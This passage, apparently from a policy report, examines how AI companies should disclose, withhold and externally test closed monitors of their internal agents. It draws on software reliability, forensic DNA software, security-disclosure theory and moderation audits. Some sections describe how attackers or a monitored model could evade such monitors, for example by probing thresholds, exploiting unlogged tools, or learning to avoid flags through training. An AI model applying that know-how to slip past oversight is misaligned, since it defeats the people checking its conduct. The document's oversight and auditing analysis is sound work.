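An older experiment shows how such differences can remain after testing. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson had removed ambiguities that other researchers encountered in an earlier version of the specification. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

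They then ran every program on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the programs never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times, or about once in a hundred tests, even though it had passed the same kind of acceptance test as the others. A program with that failure rate has about a one-in-seven chance of passing 200 random tests. A monitor with a perfect score on a small test could have similar weaknesses.

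The programs also tended to fail together. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Four students, for example, had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer works with limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and they didn't blame the specification for the shared faults they examined.

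This matters to anyone judging a closed monitor by building copies of it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post revisiting the experiment, notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing many programs to one specification. Outsiders could build ten monitors from a company's description and find that all ten catch a certain attack. The company's monitor might still miss it because of a setting that the description omits. If all ten copies labeled a session harmless, they could all be making the same mistake, especially if one language model had written them all.

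The experiment's programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications. Some proponents of running several versions of a program side by side criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

All 27 programs gave correct answers on more than 99% of the tests, so a specification can lead different people to write mostly good programs. But this specification defined every output the program had to produce, and the researchers had a reference program to determine which answers were correct. No such reference exists for deciding whether an agent's behaviour in a real session was harmful.

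### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's crime laboratory built the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, to weigh DNA evidence. For a sample that contains DNA from several people, the program calculates how many times more probable the evidence would be if the suspect had contributed than if an unknown person had. A result above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a result below 1 is evidence against it. A state commission approved FST in December 2010 after reviewing the laboratory's tests, and the laboratory began using it in April 2011.

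*People v Burrus* (Chun, 2023), a New York trial court ruling, recounts that the day after FST went into use, the laboratory learned that the program had produced a negative result, which is mathematically impossible. A programmer making unrelated changes had accidentally deleted a few words from a line of code. The laboratory restored the earlier version but also added a rule to prevent negative results.

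FST compares DNA at 15 places in the genome, called loci, where people carry different variants. Under the new rule, FST ignores a locus if the variants found there are so common that their probabilities add up to more than 0.97 in any of four population groups (Buckleton and Curran, 2020, *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*). The test summary the laboratory published in 2012 didn't mention the rule, and the program didn't show users when the rule applied.

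For more than five years the laboratory refused to let defence experts examine the code, even if a court ordered them to keep it confidential. A federal judge ordered the laboratory to give them access in 2016, and the experts found the rule. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues measured the rule's effect by running FST with and without it on the laboratory's own test samples. The rule removed data from 104 of the 439 samples, or 24%.

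They also compared 40 of the affected samples with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. According to Chun's ruling, each version of FST wrongly implicated someone 23 times, but not in the same 23 comparisons. A published error rate for these samples would therefore have looked the same with or without the rule, although the rule changed which innocent people the program implicated.

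Experts still disagree about how much harm the rule did. Matthews and colleagues, who include defence experts and lawyers, found that it skewed results towards implicating people who had not contributed DNA to the sample, though they saw no evidence of a deliberate attempt to disadvantage defendants. Buckleton and Curran testified for the prosecution in *Burrus* that the rule did not consistently favour either side and that comments in the code explained it openly. Buckleton added that, according to one of FST's developers, a mention of the rule was lost when the paper was edited for publication. Chun admitted the FST evidence, although a New Jersey appeals court had earlier concluded that scientists did not generally accept the program. Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017) reports that the laboratory had used FST in about 1,350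 cases and still stood behind its science.

Both sides do agree that FST contained a rule that its published account omitted. An assistant director of the laboratory stated in an affidavit that the laboratory had not needed to report the change because it "did not affect the methodology of the program". An AI company might similarly make its monitor skip very long sessions because they cause crashes. Its engineers could sincerely consider this a routine repair that did not need reporting, even though an outsider would see a gap in coverage.

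An outside audit didn't expose the rule either. Fourteen auditors spent four days at the laboratory in 2012, and the organisation that sent them later wrote that there had been no software upgrades since its 2010 audit. According to testimony in Chun's ruling, such auditors check whether a laboratory's procedures meet the required standards but do not test the software themselves.

### How descriptions go out of date

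The laboratory changed FST before publishing its 2012 summary, so the summary was incomplete when it appeared. A monitor's description can also be accurate when published and become misleading later, for example if engineers replace the scoring model or reword its instructions because staff complain about false alarms.

Performance can also fall when nobody changes the monitor. The company may give its agents a new tool whose logs go somewhere else, or introduce a more capable agent that makes fewer obvious mistakes. Suppose the new tool lowers monitor A's coverage from 0.999 to 0.90, and the new agent lowers its detection rate from 0.95 to 0.85. The share of harmful sessions that reach a person then falls from 94% to 76%, but the sentence about a language model and a human is still true.

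Publishing a new description every few months only partly solves this. OpenAI described its monitoring in March 2026 and again in October, but readers can't tell from the two accounts when each change took effect or how well the system performed in between. A dated list of changes would help, particularly if the company also stated which kinds of change lead it to repeat its tests. FST shows why that statement is needed, since the laboratory ran checks after adding its rule but didn't think the change worth reporting.

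### When a description was enough

The best-known recent counterexample is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. *Nature* published the paper on it in May 2024 without the code, and many scientists objected in an open letter. Google DeepMind released the code that November. By then the Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had built similar models, and MIT researchers released another, Boltz-1, the same month. Chai Discovery reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's on a standard test of how small molecules bind to proteins.

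Several conditions made this possible. The paper's supplement described the method in detailed pseudocode, a notation partway between prose and a program, and the code of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, was already public. Much of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of experimentally determined structures. Most importantly, the builders could measure their success by checking how far apart the atoms were in a predicted structure and an experimental one, and could keep working until their model did well.

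A smaller example is a widely used temperature record from the UK's Met Office, which Graham-Cumming, one of the three who wrote the 2012 argument for open code, checked in 2009. He had the data and a description of the algorithm, but not the original program. He still found mistakes, including some that had shifted the average temperature for Australia and New Zealand by up to 0.2°C in certain years before 1900. The Met Office confirmed the errors and issued a correction. Ince and colleagues use the case to argue that open code would have exposed the mistakes sooner, but it also shows that an outsider can find errors using only a description and the data.

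A closed monitor lacks most of these advantages. The sessions it reads contain private code, employees' messages and sometimes customers' information, so outsiders can't rerun it on the same data. They usually can't see which sessions it flagged. Even if they could, no experiment would show which unflagged sessions were harmful, and reviewers might disagree about borderline cases. A description as detailed as AlphaFold 3's would also have to include the monitor's prompts and thresholds, which the company may have good reasons to keep private.

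A company could supply some of the missing information by publishing a set of artificial sessions with its monitor's verdict on each. Raff found that papers with more tables were easier to reproduce, and he suspects that exact numbers help because they give people rebuilding a method a target. Published verdicts would give people rebuilding a monitor a similar target. They would be weaker evidence of how the monitor performs on real traffic, because the company could have tuned it to those sessions.

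Even if outsiders built an excellent monitor from a company's description, they would show only that the design can work. Most readers want to know whether the company's agents are monitored effectively, and the company's own monitor could still be dropping the second half of every long session. A biologist who needs a protein structure can use Boltz-1 instead of AlphaFold 3, so it hardly matters whether the two programs are identical. Someone who wants to know how well the company monitors its agents can't substitute a copy in this way.

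## What to withhold from attackers, competitors and the monitored models

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff would work inside the company, and explained why it doesn't publish everything instead. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Both are also reasons to withhold details of monitors, and a third is that the monitored models could learn from a published description how the company watches them.

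Competitors and attackers would benefit from different details. A competitor would like to know how a company runs its monitor so cheaply, but this hardly helps an attacker. A list of tools whose logs never reach the monitor would help an attacker, or a model that wanted to hide something, but would be of little use to a competitor. A company that withholds a detail "for security" should therefore be able to say who it is keeping the detail from.

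### Misusers, rivals and models

People who want a model's help with a cyberattack can change their behaviour once they know what the monitor detects. They could use the threshold to judge how far they can go, and the scoring instructions to work out what to avoid. Without these details, they can still try one request after another and note which ones get through, but secrecy slows them down, particularly if the company closes their accounts after a few attempts.

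A set of instructions can take months to refine, and rivals could copy it in an afternoon. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a paper by Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy. Swire separates the competitive motive for secrecy from the security motive because a firm's commercial interest may favour secrecy, as with a trade secret, or openness, as with a standard that attracts customers.

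The competitive reason is weaker from the public's point of view. If a rival copies a good monitor, its agents will be better supervised, which is a loss for the first company but a gain for everybody else. (Companies might invest less in monitoring if they could never keep an advantage from it, though they also have their own reasons to want their agents under control.)

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks. Even METR's staff inside Anthropic don't normally see the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs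 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other firms.

A company may also describe a commercial secret as a security matter. In 2002 a US court required Microsoft to share information about its software interfaces with competitors, but allowed it to withhold anything that might harm security if disclosed. Anderson remarks in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that Microsoft was then discovering that far more of its systems were relevant to security than anyone had thought.

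Unlike attackers and competitors, the monitored models are trained by the company, which also controls much of what they see. A model may come across a description of its monitor in its training data or find one with a search tool during a task. An agent that works on the company's own code may also open internal documents about the monitor, so a detail left off the public website may still reach it. The company can filter its training data and restrict which files its agents open, but it can't remove details that other websites have repeated.

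METR reports that a staff member who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks based a substantial part of his confidence in it on the agents lacking information about how it worked. This protection may not last, because more capable models could infer more about the system or come across details of it while working. A company can measure how much its monitor depends on this secrecy by testing it against agents given no information about it and agents given its full description. If the monitor caught 90% of attacks by the uninformed agents but only 60% by the informed ones, a leak could raise the share of attacks it misses from 10% to 40%.

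### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in a French military journal that cipher designers should assume the enemy knows how their cipher works. A good cipher stays secure when everything about it is public except the key, the secret information needed to read the messages. An army that loses a key can issue a new one the same day. If it relied on keeping the design of its cipher machines secret, the enemy would need to capture only one machine, and replacing the rest could take years.

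Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the modern example of the RSA algorithm, which protects much of the traffic on the internet. Anyone can look up the algorithm, and experts trust it mainly because researchers have attacked it vigorously for years without breaking it. Each user keeps only a private key secret.

A monitor's closest equivalent to a cryptographic key is the random draw that decides which activity it reads. Suppose a monitor reads a random quarter of an agent's risky commands. An attacker who knows this still doesn't know which commands it will read, and the chance that it reads none of ten risky commands is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The company can easily make a new draw for every command. If the monitor read the first quarter of every session, anyone who learned the rule would know when it had stopped reading.

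Thresholds and scoring instructions are poor secrets to rely on for security. A threshold with one decimal place has only about ten possible values, so an attacker who sees the monitor's responses can soon find it by trial and error. New instructions are harder to guess, but the company has to retest the monitor whenever it changes them.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to assume that attackers know how the whole system works, but it doesn't require them to publish the details. A company could build its monitor to withstand such an attacker and still keep the details private as an extra layer of protection. Monitors based on language models probably can't withstand such an attacker yet. Their judgements can change with the wording of what they read, and unlike RSA, they haven't withstood decades of public attacks.

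### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

Open-source programmers have long argued that publishing code improves security because more people can find and fix its flaws. Companies that sell closed software reply that publication helps attackers find the same flaws. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, presented a model in 2002 in which the two effects cancel out.

Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, starts from a result about how software improves with testing:

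E ≈ K / t

In the formula E = K/t, E is the probability that the next test makes the system fail, t is the amount of testing so far, and K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the amount of testing therefore halves the failure rate. The probability that a single flaw goes undetected through t random tests falls exponentially, as e^(−Eᵢt), where Eᵢ is how often a test triggers that flaw. But the failure rate of the whole system falls much more slowly, because testers find the frequent flaws early and are left with rarer ones.

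The proof assumes that testers remove each flaw as soon as they find it, so the number of remaining flaws, N, falls at the rate E, and N + Et can only decrease over time. This sum starts at N₀, the initial number of flaws, so Et can never be larger than N₀. Anderson then argues that Et stays close to a constant, K, through the long middle period of testing, which gives the formula.

Now suppose that closing the system makes each flaw λ times harder to find. If this affects only the attackers, their chance of causing a failure drops to K/(λt). If it affects the defenders as well, their t hours of testing have been worth only t/λ, and the two λs cancel:

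K / (λ × t/λ) = K / t

The next table gives an example with K = 10, 1,000 hours of testing by the defenders, and λ = 5. (Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.)

| Who can see the code | Failure rate | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders and attackers | K/t | 100 hours |
| Defenders only | K/(λt) | 500 hours |
| Neither | K/t | 100 hours |

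A closed monitor resembles the middle row, because the company's staff can see the code and outsiders can't. Anderson expects the staff's advantage to disappear for ordinary commercial software. A few dozen employees may test a product with the code, but tens of thousands of outsiders then test it without the code, and their testing soon outweighs the employees' even if λ is 100.

Closed monitors don't have those outside testers. A customer may report a word processor crash, but when a monitor misses a harmful session, no error message appears and the user responsible has no reason to tell anyone. The company's own staff therefore do most of the useful testing, and the two λs don't cancel.

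In an extension of Anderson's model, if outsiders added s hours of testing once they could see the code, the failure rate would be K/(t + s) instead of K/(λt). Publishing the code would make the monitor safer only if s were larger than (λ − 1)t. In the example, outsiders would have to add more than 4,000 hours to the employees' 1,000, and the company would have to hear about every flaw they found. A widely used public tool might attract that much testing. A monitor that one company runs on its own agents probably wouldn't, unless the company paid for it.

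The result also depends on assumptions that Anderson lists in his later chapter: the system has enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws are independent and identically distributed, people discover them at random, and somebody fixes each one immediately.

Outsiders can't fix a flaw in a closed monitor, but they can report it to the company, which runs the monitor centrally and can repair it everywhere at once. Users of ordinary software have to install repairs themselves, and Anderson notes that most attacks on networks in his day used flaws that many users had left unrepaired although a fix was available. For a monitor, a private report to the company can therefore do nearly as much good as a public one, provided the company acts on it.

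Companies don't always act on reports of flaws. A study that Anderson cites found that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. He recalls security vendors that kept quiet about flaws and repaired them only when forced to, for example by television coverage. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Such delays are the best argument against leaving disclosure to the company, and Anderson saw opinion moving towards publication after a fixed notice period.

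The flaws in a monitor are unlikely to be independent either. A scoring model that incorrectly scores one kind of behaviour may miss it in thousands of sessions. Anderson describes an obscure system with related flaws that failed badly. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that protect bank card PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had delayed both the attacks and the scrutiny that might have led to a better design.

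Attackers also need only one flaw, and they don't search at random. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take about a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but the chance that they include the one the attacker found is about 0.1%. This favours attackers whether or not the system is open, and suggests that a company shouldn't count on fixing every flaw before someone exploits it.

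Anderson's result is that open and closed systems are equally secure under ideal conditions, and he doesn't claim that this holds in practice. He compares it to a theorem in economics that well-behaved auctions all raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and the theorem helps economists identify which conditions make the difference. A monitor of internal agents departs from the ideal in two important ways: its misses are invisible, and outsiders do little of the testing. Both favour keeping the implementation private.

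### Swire's conditions for useful disclosure

Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasts two clichés. Computer scientists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. The article he was announcing explains when each is right. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it, and the model asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders:

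| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Disclosure tends to help defenders when many third parties use the same system, nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and no central authority can make them all improve their defences. Secrecy works better when, as in a military, the defenders can identify one another and take orders from a common command. A company's monitoring team meets the conditions for secrecy, because it is a known group of employees and a manager can tell them to change a setting without disclosing it publicly.

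If an outside auditor can find a weakness in the scoring instructions that the company's staff overlooked, those instructions belong in the information-sharing cell. The sensible policy there is to show them only to the auditor.

Swire's 2001 draft adds that secrecy is most useful against a first attack. A trespasser may fall into a pit covered with leaves, but anyone who survives will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. Firewalls and mass-market software face thousands of attacks that take little effort, from people who share what they learn, so hidden traps don't protect them for long. But a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. The 2004 article uses L for how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004).

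A blocking monitor reveals something about its rules each time it stops an action, and people who keep testing it will gradually learn what it allows. An asynchronous monitor that silently passes cases to reviewers reveals much less. Secrecy should therefore protect the asynchronous monitors that companies mostly use on their internal agents for longer than it protects the blocking ones that customers encounter.

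Training can remove this advantage. If a company penalises a model during training whenever the monitor flags it, the model in effect makes a very large number of attempts and receives the result of each. It could learn to avoid flags without reading a description of the monitor.

Swire also asks whether attackers already know what a disclosure would tell them. Shostack + Friends Blog quotes him as arguing that open-source advocates implicitly assume they do. The blog disputes his account and distinguishes a public market in such information from restricted sharing and an underground market. A detail missing from the public market may already be for sale underground, so a company can't assume that attackers lack it just because its public description omits it.

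Swire's analysis of surveillance supports secrecy on security grounds. He concludes that improved security alone probably wouldn't justify opening up Carnivore, an FBI system for intercepting email, although other reasons might. One is accountability, since outsiders may need to check that the people running a system obey the law. Outsiders may similarly need to check whether a company that runs a monitor keeps its public promises.

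### Publishing a coverage figure

In March 2026 a member of OpenAI's monitoring team shared the company's claim of 99.9% coverage on a public forum and answered questions about it. One reader worried that publishing the exact monitoring rate could help future models that know about the monitoring, have become better at pursuing long-term aims, and want to evade it. But the reader conceded that a sufficiently capable model might assume that someone monitors everything anyway, in which case publishing the rate would do little harm.

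The OpenAI employee replied that other AI companies seemed to be doing worse on monitoring resources, coverage and capability, and that on balance trying to make such monitoring an industry norm seemed more important. This reply argues for the benefits of disclosure without estimating the risk. The argument fits Swire's conditions well, because other companies are third parties whose defences could improve if they copied OpenAI's.

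A figure as high as 99.9% is also fairly safe to publish. It might discourage misbehaviour by showing a model that the monitor will almost certainly read what it does. Knowing which activity makes up the remaining 0.1% would be more useful to a model trying to avoid the monitor, and a company could keep its description of that activity general without weakening its case for a norm. In the same discussion, the employee wrote that OpenAI checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models. That should reassure an auditor who worries about shared blind spots, but it is of little use to an attacker.

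Disclosing coverage is riskier when coverage is low. A company that said it reads one session in 5,000 would be telling attackers they will probably go unnoticed. The figure would also embarrass the company, so if it withheld the figure, outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was security or reputation. An auditor could see the figure privately and publish whether it meets an agreed minimum.

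### Releasing a monitor openly

In October 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. A user gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. It can serve as the scoring stage of a monitor, and users build the logging, sampling and human review around it.

Because everyone has the same weights, outsiders can repeat one another's tests of the model. A hospital or bank can run it on its own servers without sending confidential records to an AI company. Small firms that could never develop such a model pay only to run one. These are the many third-party users Swire expects disclosure to help most.

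But attackers can practise on a private copy of an openly released monitor, where no company sees their attempts or closes their accounts. OpenAI also can't recall or repair copies people have already downloaded. Anderson's chapter cites an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that publishing a flaw may do net harm, because repaired software becomes only slightly harder to attack while unrepaired software becomes trivially easy to attack. This argument applies much more to openly released monitors than to one a company runs centrally.

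Users can reduce the risk by keeping their policy and threshold private, so that attackers who know the model don't know what it is set to flag. This resembles encryption with a public algorithm and a secret key, but a policy against fraud, for example, is much easier to guess than a key.

Tests of gpt-oss-safeguard reveal little about how well OpenAI monitors its own agents, because the March 2026 system used a different model.

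### What to publish, delay or show privately

Showing a detail privately is also risky, because every additional reader is someone an attacker could target. METR (2026) disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for running public models. METR investigated and believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

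Companies also have to decide how much an outsider needs to see, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards for this exist yet. Companies could reasonably show an auditor any detail that could change the auditor's conclusion, even if it is commercially sensitive, and limit what the auditor can copy rather than what they can see.

Delaying publication is most useful for weaknesses that the company can repair. The company can tell auditors about a weakness immediately and publish it after the repair. If the repair isn't finished by a set deadline, the company could disclose that the weakness exists and what kind of harm it affects, without explaining how to exploit it. A partner could then add its own safeguards, and the company would have a reason to finish the repair.

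These arguments suggest the following division for a monitor that one company runs on its own agents. "Attacker" includes a model that tries to evade the monitor.

| Part of the specification | Value to an auditor | Value to an attacker | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms the monitor should catch | High, since it defines a miss | Low, since most are easy to guess | Publish |
| Types of data it reads | High | Moderate, since omissions stand out | Publish the main types, show omissions privately |
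| Total coverage, with its denominator | High | Low if coverage is high, high if it is low | Publish, or publish an auditor's verdict if low |
| Coverage by tool or team | High | High, since it locates unread activity | Show privately |
| Random draw of what to read | Moderate, for checking afterwards | Very high beforehand | Show privately after a delay |
| Type of scoring model | Moderate | Low to moderate | Publish |
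| Scoring instructions and threshold | High | High | Show privately |
| Review steps and response times | High | Moderate, since slow periods stand out | Publish typical times, show staffing privately |
| Detection and false-alarm rates, with test sizes | High | Low | Publish |
| Individual cases the monitor missed | High | High | Show privately |
| Known gaps | High | High until repaired | Show privately at once, publish after repair or a deadline |
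| Version, date and list of changes | High | Low if the list is general | Publish |
| Code and model weights | High | High | Show privately, unless many others need the same monitor |

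## Testing a closed monitor from the outside

An outsider can test a monitor without seeing its code or instructions by giving it cases and counting what it flags. This takes only black-box access, so the company can keep its prompts, threshold and weights private. The usefulness of the counts depends on which cases the tester chooses, how many there are, and whether the company handles them like any other traffic.

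### A seeded test, step by step

An auditor might want to know how well a company's monitor catches coding agents that use passwords without permission. Before anyone builds a test case, the auditor and the company agree in writing on what counts as harm. A definition that looks clear may not settle whether an agent does harm by using a password that the engineer gave it last week for a different task. Two people can label a sample of sessions separately, and if they often disagree, the definition needs more work. Cases that remain borderline belong in a separate group.

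The two sides also agree on what counts as a catch. It could be a score above the threshold, an alert, or a person opening the case within four hours. Without this agreement, the company could later count a session as a catch because its monitor scored it highly, even if nobody saw it.

The auditor then builds the harmful cases, which can come from several sources. Reconstructions of past incidents are realistic, but there are few of them and the company has probably tuned its monitor to them. Testers can also have an agent act out the harm in a closed environment, with a password that opens nothing of value. A language model can write thousands of synthetic sessions with little effort, though they tend to resemble one another. Real sessions that testers have edited to include a harmful act keep the irregularities of ordinary work, but each one takes time to make. Because a monitor may do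 well on one kind and badly on another, the auditor should report each kind separately.

The harmless test cases need as much care as the harmful ones. If they are all routine sessions, the monitor can easily tell them apart from the harmful ones, and its measured false-alarm rate will be too low. The set should therefore include sessions that look suspicious but aren't, such as one in which an agent logs in with a password the engineer supplied. Matched pairs are particularly informative. If two sessions differ only in whether the engineer gave permission and the monitor flags both, it is reacting to password use in general.

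One person keeps the key that shows which cases are harmful, and the staff who run the monitor or review its flags don't see it. Account names, dates and file sizes must not reveal which cases are harmful. The auditor can leave a sealed copy of the key with a third party before the test, so that neither side can relabel a case after seeing the result.

Test cases should enter the system where real sessions do. An auditor who pastes a transcript directly into the scoring model learns nothing about the stages before and after it, and the system can miss harm at any of them, as the earlier calculation with coverage, detection and escalation showed. The auditor should therefore report both the detection rate and the share of all harmful test cases that raised an alert.

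Finally, the auditor publishes the counts for every kind of case, including any that the system failed to process, along with the monitor's version, the date and the uncertainty.

### What the counts can support

A monitor that flags all 300 harmful cases in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%. If it misses a share *p* of such cases, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the monitor would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. Statisticians usually take one in twenty as the limit, which makes a miss rate of about 1% the 95% upper confidence bound.

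Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three":

| Harmful cases, all flagged | Miss rate that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound rises quickly once the monitor misses anything. With three misses in 300, the observed miss rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%.

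The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 scenarios and had a language model produce ten versions of each, a monitor that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other nine. In the worst case the 300 cases carry no more information than 30, and the bound is nearly 10%.

Establishing a low false-alarm rate takes even more cases. A monitor that flags none of 300 harmless sessions could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless sessions. To support a claimed rate of 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 harmless sessions with no flags.

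Even accurate detection and false-alarm rates can mislead when harm is rare. If 10 of a million sessions are harmful, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate will flag 9 of them and about 1,000 harmless sessions, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. If 1,000 of the sessions were harmful, the same monitor would flag 900 of them and about 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half its flags would be correct. A seeded test in which half the cases are harmful can't show this problem, because almost every flag in it will be correct.

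This is one reason companies put a second automated check after the first. If the second check discards 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the real ones, reviewers receive about 10 false flags and 8 real ones. But the whole system now catches fewer of the harmful sessions, about 81%.

Neither rate carries over to unfamiliar harms. The 1% bound applies to sessions like the 300 in the test, and nobody can randomly sample harms that nobody has thought of. If agents cause damage in a new way, the monitor might flag all of it or none of it, and the test gives no reason to expect either. The false-alarm rate can also change when engineers give agents a new tool, because harmless sessions then look different from those in the test. The company may also loosen the monitor's instructions to catch the new harm, which usually adds false alarms.

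### Five commercial moderation services

An audit of services that screen text for websites suggests how much both rates can vary, even between familiar kinds of harm. A website sends the service a comment and gets back scores for categories such as hate speech. The weights are private, and the developers often don't disclose which version is running. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these services in 2024 with more than five million queries, drawn from four collections of text with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples.

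The Civil Comments collection contains long comments in which the hate is mostly explicit, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus contains real posts that often rely on stereotypes and insinuation.

| Service | Detection rate, explicit | False-alarm rate, explicit | Detection rate, implicit | False-alarm rate, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 92% | 8% | 75% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 98% | 58% | 78% | 50% |
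| Microsoft Azure | 72% | 20% | 58% | 32% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74% | 17% | 47% | 9% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 79% | 3% | 45% | 22% |

A website that tested Perspective only on the first collection would have expected it to catch four in five hateful posts and raise few false alarms. On the second collection, Perspective missed more than half of them, and its false-alarm rate was about seven times as high. Google's service caught the largest share of explicit hate because it also flagged most of the harmless comments.

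Averages also hid failures that affected particular groups. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic, though only half of the sentences were hateful. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers wrote 34 pairs of neutral sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned, and compared the scores. They concluded from these comparisons and other tests that the services often rely on words such as "black" to predict hate.

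The false-alarm and detection rates partly reflect the researchers' choices. The services define hate speech in different ways, and some don't define their categories clearly, so Hartmann and colleagues had to decide which of each service's scores matched the labels in each collection. They also found signs that poorly set thresholds caused some of the errors. Websites can choose their own thresholds, so their results could be better or worse. The researchers repeated two of their three experiments about three months later and got consistent results.

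People can disagree even about the correct label. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community labelled each post. None of the eight reliably matched their labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. A company's auditors may similarly disagree about whether an agent that worked around an error message did anything wrong, and a test that reports only the majority verdict hides that disagreement.

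Chance and Chang also tried to correct the errors by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. They could do this only with systems that take their policy from the prompt, and the definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. An outsider can find failures in a closed monitor the same way but can't test a fix.

Anyone can send text to a commercial moderation service, but because of rate limits, part of the 2024 audit took two weeks of continuous requests. Outsiders need a company's permission to test the monitor it uses on its internal agents.

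### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have an advantage over AI companies when they check a closed monitor, because patients' records eventually show who became ill. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient every 15 minutes for risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had properly tested it.

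*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The researchers defined it by official surveillance criteria, or by diagnostic codes combined with clinical signs.

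Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. They found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

At a score of 6 or more, within the range Epic recommended for alerts, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It detected 33% of sepsis cases, and its false-alarm rate was about 17%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

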